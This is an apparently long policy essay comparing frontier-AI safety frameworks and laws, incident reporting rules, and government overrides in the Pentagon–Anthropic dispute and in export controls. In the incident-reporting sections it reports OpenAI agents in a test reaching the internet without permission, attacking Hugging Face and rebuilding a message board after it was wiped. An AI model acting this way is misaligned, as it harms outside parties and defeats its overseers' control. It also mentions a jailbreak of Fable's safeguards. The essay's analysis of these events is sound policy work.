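*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, published in March, a few weeks after Anthropic rewrote its policy, argues that such frameworks adapt poorly to events outside the company. Anthropic's case fits this diagnosis. Its old policy set out in detail what staff should do when their own model crossed a threshold, but when a rival's model did so, it provided mainly for Anthropic possibly lowering its safeguards. The new promises take rivals into account, but no company can verify its competitors' safeguards alone. Anthropic has to judge them from outside, and it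 warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to do so.

### The November 2026 statement

The criticism returned when Anthropic went public. On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

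*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three charges: that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning about it, that it dropped its promises to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center's newsletter, reports more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The share sale still raised over $81 billion.

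The charge about the pause is accurate. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair to the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained at length, but it better describes some of the earlier edits. The breadth of the coalition shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, since people who want AI faster and people who want it stopped signed for different reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) had suggested a month earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

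Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson had defended its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also pointed to its policy on when to slow development. Since February, that policy had required it to slow down only in the two situations that depend on rivals.

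The closest thing to a reply came on November 30 from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defended the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one developer attracts staff and customers, which pushes others to copy it. Amodei conceded "a real tension", because the strategy works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

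Amodei proposed legislation and also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

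These steps are evidence against the view that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. They also show that a company can pause without having promised to, as Anthropic had stated in version 3.1. But a company that made no such promise can resume without breaking a commitment, and rivals and the public have little basis for predicting how long the pause will last.

### Developers outside the rule

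Even if every leading company held to its thresholds, there would still be developers that had promised nothing. The most important of these release open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models were about four months behind the frontier in cyber performance, according to The Decoder's account of the AI Security Institute's tests. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or stop people from training away its refusals.

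Followers can also learn directly from the leaders through distillation, in which a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can transfer much of an ability without the follower stealing the weights. It doesn't transfer safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers and account bans, and the follower can delete refusals from the training data.

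Anthropic's original policy included protection against distillation for models at its ordinary safety level. Anthropic removed it in version 2.0, reasoning that those models had not reached dangerous thresholds. That makes sense for the harm one model can do, but a distilled model also helps a trailing developer towards the next threshold, and safeguards that begin at that threshold come too late to prevent this.

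A threshold at the leading companies therefore delays misuse. Suppose a company finishes a dangerous model and withholds it for three months, and followers are normally four months behind. A follower that works independently still catches up four months after the model was finished. One that depends entirely on distillation can't begin until the release, so it catches up seven months after the model was finished. Most followers probably fall in between.

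How much those months help depends on what people do with them. If maintainers with early access fix 20% of the remaining software flaws each month, they will have fixed about 59% after four months (1 − 0.8⁴) and 79% after seven. If nobody gives them access, the delay protects them only until the follower catches up. Either way, those months make little difference to a defence that takes years to build, such as new vaccine factories.

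The same lag limits how long a leader can stop. A single 14-day wait uses about a ninth of a four-month lead, while a four-month pause uses all of it. A company that expects to need a longer pause would have to persuade its followers to stop as well, or accept that someone else will soon have a model just as dangerous.

The risk of losing control inside a leading company comes from that company's own systems, so the company has much less excuse for dropping safeguards such as internal monitoring when its rivals do.

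## Writing thresholds into law

Anthropic could change its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself. A legislature can take that choice away from companies, and can also bind developers that made no such promise. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws for frontier models. Each law uses training compute to help determine which developers it covers, but the laws differ in what they require and who can enforce them.

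### The laws side by side

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years |
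| Models used internally | Doubtful if the company never markets the model | Framework must cover them; confidential risk summaries go to the state | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
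| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Position in December 2026 | In force for new general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The European threshold is the most flexible. Crossing 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model as capable as those above it, and it can change the threshold. In California and New York, only the legislature can change the number, so those thresholds are more likely to become outdated as training gets more efficient.

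The two states use the same compute and revenue thresholds, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the RAISE Act its final form, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving work out of pretraining. The text doesn't specify whether the compute another model uses to generate training data also counts.

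Revenue is an odd measure of a developer's size. A company that has raised billions from investors but sold little must publish basic facts about its models and report critical incidents, yet it needs no safety framework. New York's original bill would have covered such a company more fully. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train.

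For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in Europe and, according to the law firm O'Melveny, $1 million per violation in California. The company would take in $1 million every 26 minutes. California's attorney general could allege several violations, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. Still, a company choosing between a month's delay and a $1 million penalty would have a strong financial reason to pay.

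Both states cover internal use, but loosely. A large developer has to review its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, a duty set out for California in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It also has to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can specify another "reasonable schedule", according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but in New York the state has to agree to the change. A model still in testing, like most of those in the Hugging Face incident, may not count as in use.

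The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, six days before many of the remaining rules were due to start. The amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. "High-risk" here mostly describes how people use a system, for example to screen job applicants. The amendment did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the main duties of frontier developers. The Commission's power to fine those developers began on August 2 as planned, although they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

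### Whose line the law enforces

California and New York require a large developer's framework to describe how the company defines its capability thresholds, tests for them and applies safeguards. The company has to follow the framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. But neither law sets a minimum for the thresholds. In July 2025, California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that a draft of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. In November 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still found no substantive standard in California law that a frontier model had to meet before release.

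SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which SaferAI had found to be common before the law took effect. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. The first has promised to halt if its monitors miss more than 5% of sabotage attempts, and the second has promised to "consider appropriate measures". If both sets of monitors miss 10% and both companies carry on, the attorney general can penalise the first company but probably not the second.

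A company can also change its framework. Both states give it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, but no official has to accept the justification. A developer could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser rule the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. Anthropic needed no one's permission when it dropped its promise to pause, almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

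The Commission has a stronger basis for objecting to a loose threshold, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever they promise in their own documents. The voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. Signatories still choose how much risk to accept, but the Commission can demand access to a model, test it and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers will matter only if the Commission has enough expertise to challenge a company's judgement and is willing to do so.

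### The case for starting with disclosure

Legislators don't know where the thresholds should be, which is a good reason not to write them into statute yet. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 1047 supports this argument, since reasoning models undermined its compute threshold almost immediately.

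A disclosure duty is also easier to enforce. A court can use documents and witnesses to determine whether a company ran the tests it promised. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, which experts could dispute for years. Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies therefore have more to lose by exaggerating their precautions than they did when frameworks were voluntary.

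*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how to implement SB 53, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies check their claims.

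Singer and colleagues think that early decisions about implementation will shape how California manages these risks for years. Officials must decide which companies to cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how to sort incident reports by importance. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

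Carnegie disclosed that some contributors to the study have since joined organisations affected by the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. This is a reason to read the study with some care, but a more important weakness in its argument is that California has so far put much more of the trust into law than the verification.

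SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, though the July 2025 draft would have required one every year from 2030. California has since passed SB 813, which creates a system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Moses points out that neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires a yearly independent audit, as LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*.

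An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework even if nobody agrees on where the thresholds should be. Scientific uncertainty is therefore a good reason to let companies set their own thresholds for now, but not to let them check their own compliance.

The evidence will also reach the public slowly. New York exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public-records law, and the first annual report, with anonymised information about incidents, is due in 2028. California's government already wants more than disclosure. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require more incident reporting.

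### Which incidents a company has to report

In July 2026, Booth reported that California and New York required companies to disclose an incident only if it could have killed or seriously injured over 50 people, or destroyed over $1 billion of property. Booth's conclusion that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack was probably right, but the statutes are more complicated. Both states recognise the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists them for California.

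| What happens | What makes it reportable | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | A death or bodily injury results | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results from it; "catastrophic" means over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | A death or bodily injury results | No |
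| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | It shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion applies directly to only one kind of incident. A single injury is enough for two other kinds, which makes the law stricter than the July reports suggested. But it is also weaker than they suggested, because these three kinds all require actual harm, so a near miss doesn't qualify as any of them.

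LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, also concluded that three of the four categories did not apply to the attack. It thought the attack might meet parts of the fourth but found this far from clear. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board after the company wiped the old one, which looks like getting around controls but isn't obviously deception. The test had asked them to attack software, though not to break out of OpenAI's network, so lawyers could argue over whether the exception for tests applies. Someone would also have to show that the agents' behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

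California officials agreed with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The amended RAISE Act could not have required disclosure in July either, because it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

Under this wording, if a foreign government stole the weights of a model that OpenAI had rated Critical, OpenAI would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt, unless the model had also deceived OpenAI. By then it would be too late to warn the people at risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, from the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, also counts thefts of weights that cause property damage. But that definition helps determine which employees the law protects, not what the company has to report.

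### How the reporting bar rose

Earlier bills covered incidents even when no one had been injured. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered those that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* includes among these incidents a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of controls.

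New York's legislature took a similar approach in 2025. The bill it passed would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents. These could include break-ins by outsiders or alarming behaviour by a model, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The bill also prohibited the release of a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have given the state some basis for rejecting a company's own threshold.

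Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then replaced much of the text with California's. They kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted the narrower list of incidents and dropped the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases.

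Alex Bores, who sponsored the original bill, said it would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z for the change. Bores isn't neutral, but the claim about disclosure is plausible. An attack that nobody had requested fits the earlier approach well. The original version would also have been in force, since it would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, in the spring of 2026. Hochul's objection has some merit too, since companies and officials could easily disagree about what increases a risk.

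A duty to report the attack itself would have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed the attack one day after linking it to its agents. A lower reporting threshold would have been more useful in late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If the law had required OpenAI to report this within 72 hours, the state would have known by early June, about five weeks before the break-in. An official could then have asked what OpenAI had done about it, and that question might have led someone at the company to connect the later warnings.

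If the reporting threshold is too low, trivial reports could bury the serious ones. A duty to report every flag that an automated monitor raises could overwhelm a small office. Legislators could instead require reports of any unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and of any escape from a test environment to the internet, without producing an unmanageable number. Anthropic's search of its own test transcripts found only four cases of such unauthorised access. New York's office may be able to add a similar requirement itself, because the Act authorises it to consider additional reporting requirements.

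The EU's Code of Practice is closer to this approach. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, even if nobody has been injured. Its weakness is that the Act may not apply to a research model that the company never intends to market.

Someone also has to investigate after a report, but LaRoche points out that none of the three state laws specifies what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. New York requires developers to keep, for five years, the information they redact from published documents, but not records of what a model did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI controlled what outside investigators could examine. A duty to preserve the transcripts and a secure copy of the model would at least keep the evidence available for an independent inquiry.

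### The ten gaps in Britain's rules

Britain has no law for frontier AI safety. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps that this leaves. The AI Security Institute isn't a regulator, and the committee warns that developers' voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and public testers disagree about safety.

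Comparing the committee's list with the other laws shows that most of the gaps are not unique to Britain.

| Gap in Britain | What the EU, California and New York have |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Companies choose how much risk to accept |
| Legal powers to get access to models | The European Commission has them; the state laws do not provide them |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The EU's Code generally expects outside evaluators; the states require companies to describe how they use them |
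| Controls on internal use, training and containment | The states require companies to manage internal risks but set no standard |
| Safety evidence before release | Companies have to produce reports, but no regulator has to approve a release |
| Mandatory incident reporting | All three require it, with different bars |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission has them; the state laws do not provide them |
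| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No separate safety standard for models with downloadable weights |
| Liability and redress | New York's Act gives victims no new right to sue |
| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 53 protects some employees; the RAISE Act has no such provision |

The committee thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. None of the other laws fully leaves that decision to government, although the Commission has some say through its power to restrict a model.

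The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside rules for known risks. Such a duty could reduce the problem of companies setting their own thresholds, because a court could ask whether a developer had done enough even if it had followed its own framework. It would also leave developers less certain about what the law required until regulators or courts had decided some cases. British powers would have limited reach over development itself because, as the committee notes, companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models.

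## Withstanding officials who set safeguards aside

Officials who can write a threshold into law can usually remove it, and often they should be able to, because voters elect governments partly to decide which risks are worth taking. A regime therefore needs a way to distinguish an ordinary policy change from an override made for reasons other than the evidence.

### Three tests for an override

Officials rarely admit to ignoring evidence, and their motives are hard to prove. Three questions about what they did are easier to answer.

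1. Did they address the evidence behind the safeguard? They don't have to agree with it. A government can accept that a model makes attacks more likely and still decide that its benefits are worth the risk.
2. Did they follow the procedure that the law sets for such a decision?
3. Can a court, a legislature or the voters review the decision, with enough information and in time to correct a mistake?

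A decision that passes all three tests is legitimate, even if it turns out to be unwise. Failing the evidence test is the main sign of an override. Skipping the procedure makes the override worse because it removes a chance for someone to raise the evidence, and secrecy does too because it stops anyone from raising the evidence later.

The tests apply equally to officials who add restrictions. If a government bans one company's model but leaves an equally dangerous rival on sale, it reduces the risk only a little, and developers learn that good relations with officials matter more than test results.

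### Repealing the 2023 order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the 10²⁶ notification rule and also required developers to tell the government how they protected a model's weights and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office, in an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda.

The repeal easily passes the procedure test, since a president may revoke a predecessor's order. Voters also had notice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, quotes the campaign promise to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". Congress or a later president could restore the rule.

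Trump repealed Biden's reporting rule without giving evidence against it. His order gave one general justification for all 78 cancellations and didn't discuss what developers had reported or whether 10²⁶ operations was the right threshold. Less than 17 months later, his administration was asking developers to show it their models before release. Biden's rule would have required developers to give it some information, although only about models above a compute threshold that was already becoming outdated.

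### Federal action against state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. The order also put some federal broadband money at risk for states that kept such laws. The main argument was that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules, and that one light national standard would help the United States compete. That concern is reasonable, especially for small companies, but it doesn't address the risk of catastrophe, which was the reason for California's SB 53.

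In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The president could remove the federal reporting rule with one signature, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress. SB 53 took effect as planned, three weeks after the administration's order on state AI laws.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

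In 2026 officials tried to remove a safeguard that Anthropic had set for itself, contract terms that limited how the military could use its Claude models. The terms applied regardless of the models' measured capability, so the case did not involve a threshold, but it has an unusually full public record. Most of the facts here come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats nearly all of them as undisputed.

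US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

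Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes possible things that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. The argument about weapons depends largely on test results, which the Pentagon could have checked. The argument about surveillance is more political, so elected officials have a stronger claim to settle it.

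On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needed it.

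Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3, based on a March 2 four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract. On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft of that contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

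Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27, and her decision addresses much the same questions as the three tests. On the question of evidence, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, but the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it.

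The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post. The law also requires the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. Lin found no sign that it had done either. An obvious alternative was to end the contract, which the Pentagon was free to do and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

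The Pentagon had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review actions under that law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court sided with the Pentagon two to one on September 25.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
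|---|---|---|
| What makes a supplier a risk | The prospect of covert sabotage by an adversary | What the supplier does to limit the product, whatever its motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Whether the process was fair | No, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |

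The courts interpreted different statutes, so both could be right about what counts as a risk. They disagree more directly about motive and fairness. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, sides with the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought the 2018 law covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA warns that the majority's reading lets the Pentagon treat openly negotiated licence terms as a security threat.

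The appeals court had some evidence for its view. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a military can't easily rely on a tool that may refuse. The district court examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued about whether it could trust Anthropic, so it never really addressed the evidence behind the limit on that use.

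The exclusion under the 2018 law still stood in November. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling went against most of the wider measures, but Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal.

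If the appeals court's decision stands, developers will find it harder to keep their safety frameworks. A developer that restricts a dangerous use by contract and refuses to lift the restriction could lose its business with the military and with military contractors.

### Government control over releases

The administration wanted fewer limits on Claude's military use, but it soon restricted who else could use Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, S&P Global and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describe the main steps.

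| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | Commerce exempted selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees for Mythos 5. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
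| July 8 | The administration was reported to have cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it |

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours of receiving the June 12 letter.

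The two sides disagreed about the facts. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts. Rozenshtein is a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws. It said the government already knew about those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

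The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and it can impose that requirement by letter, without public consultation.

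Using these powers to restrict access to a model was new. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce may not have had it already. The letter also applied to foreigners everywhere, although the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that Fable's users never see its weights or code. Commerce could reply that access allows distillation, but that is a better argument for limiting heavy use than for cutting off every foreign customer.

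The June 12 order does better on the evidence test than the repeal of Biden's rule, because officials were responding to a specific demonstration. Concern about Mythos's cyber abilities had also proved reasonable in April. Even the Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate. But Commerce published no standard that Fable had failed, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order had more to do with the company than with the measured risk.

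These actions are also hard to challenge in court. The government didn't publish the letter, and the export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued anyway, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. OpenAI's delay gave courts no order to review because the company had agreed to a request. The Center for American Progress reasonably doubts that the agreement was voluntary, since it came two weeks after Anthropic had lost access to its own market.

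Unpredictable restrictions also give developers a reason to disclose less. Anthropic had publicly described how dangerous Mythos was and briefed officials before giving outsiders access. If such openness leads to a shutdown that a quieter rival avoids, other companies will be more tempted to understate what their models can do.

### What the president said from September to November

Trump's public position changed several times that autumn. The Associated Press reported that on September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force was to consult groups including consumers, religious groups and AI companies, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)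 found no account of its powers. Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The evidence about AI doesn't explain these shifts well. Some of the most alarming facts were public before the "hoax" remark. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July and declared GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on September 1. The UN scientific panel's brief on the attack, published on September 21, mostly interpreted events that were already known. A more likely influence on the task force is a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, which CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. AI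 was also an issue in the November elections. New evidence that month, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, was if anything a reason for more regulation.

The remarks are less contradictory than they seem. Someone can dismiss the risk of human extinction and still worry about cyberattacks, as the June restrictions suggest the administration did. "Guardrails" may also mean something much lighter than "robust regulation". But a developer couldn't have worked out from any of these statements which test result would lead the government to act.

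### The officials' own case

The strongest argument for the officials is that voters can remove them. The appeals court held that the president and the secretary are the ones "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

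This argument is convincing about who should make military decisions, and Amodei publicly accepted that private companies shouldn't make them. It justifies finding another supplier, but not forbidding military contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work or telling the housing finance regulator to stop using it. Voters also can't hold officials to account for a release framework that nobody outside has read.

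Officials also have good reason to distrust rules that companies write for themselves. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. On the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic published the version of its safety policy that dropped its promise to pause. Nothing suggests the events were connected, but an official could fairly ask why the government should treat one of the company's limits as fixed when the company had just rewritten another. The government could best respond to that distrust by setting its own public standards.

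Officials most often cite competition with China when they argue against slowing down. American developers could lose their lead if a rule delays them by several months and Chinese developers ignore it. But restrictions imposed by officials also put that lead at risk. The June letter initially cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls of this kind would make it hard for American companies to attract the foreign researchers they depend on.

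### What a threshold can do against an override

A published threshold sets the condition for government action before anyone knows which company will meet it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule restricted public access to any model whose safeguards failed in more than 5% of attempts to obtain a working exploit. If testers succeeded 8% of the time with Fable and 7% with a rival, the government would have to restrict both or explain why it had spared one. If they succeeded only 2% of the time with Fable, it would have to explain why it was restricting Fable at all. The two sides would still have argued about the testing, but a third party could have repeated the tests.

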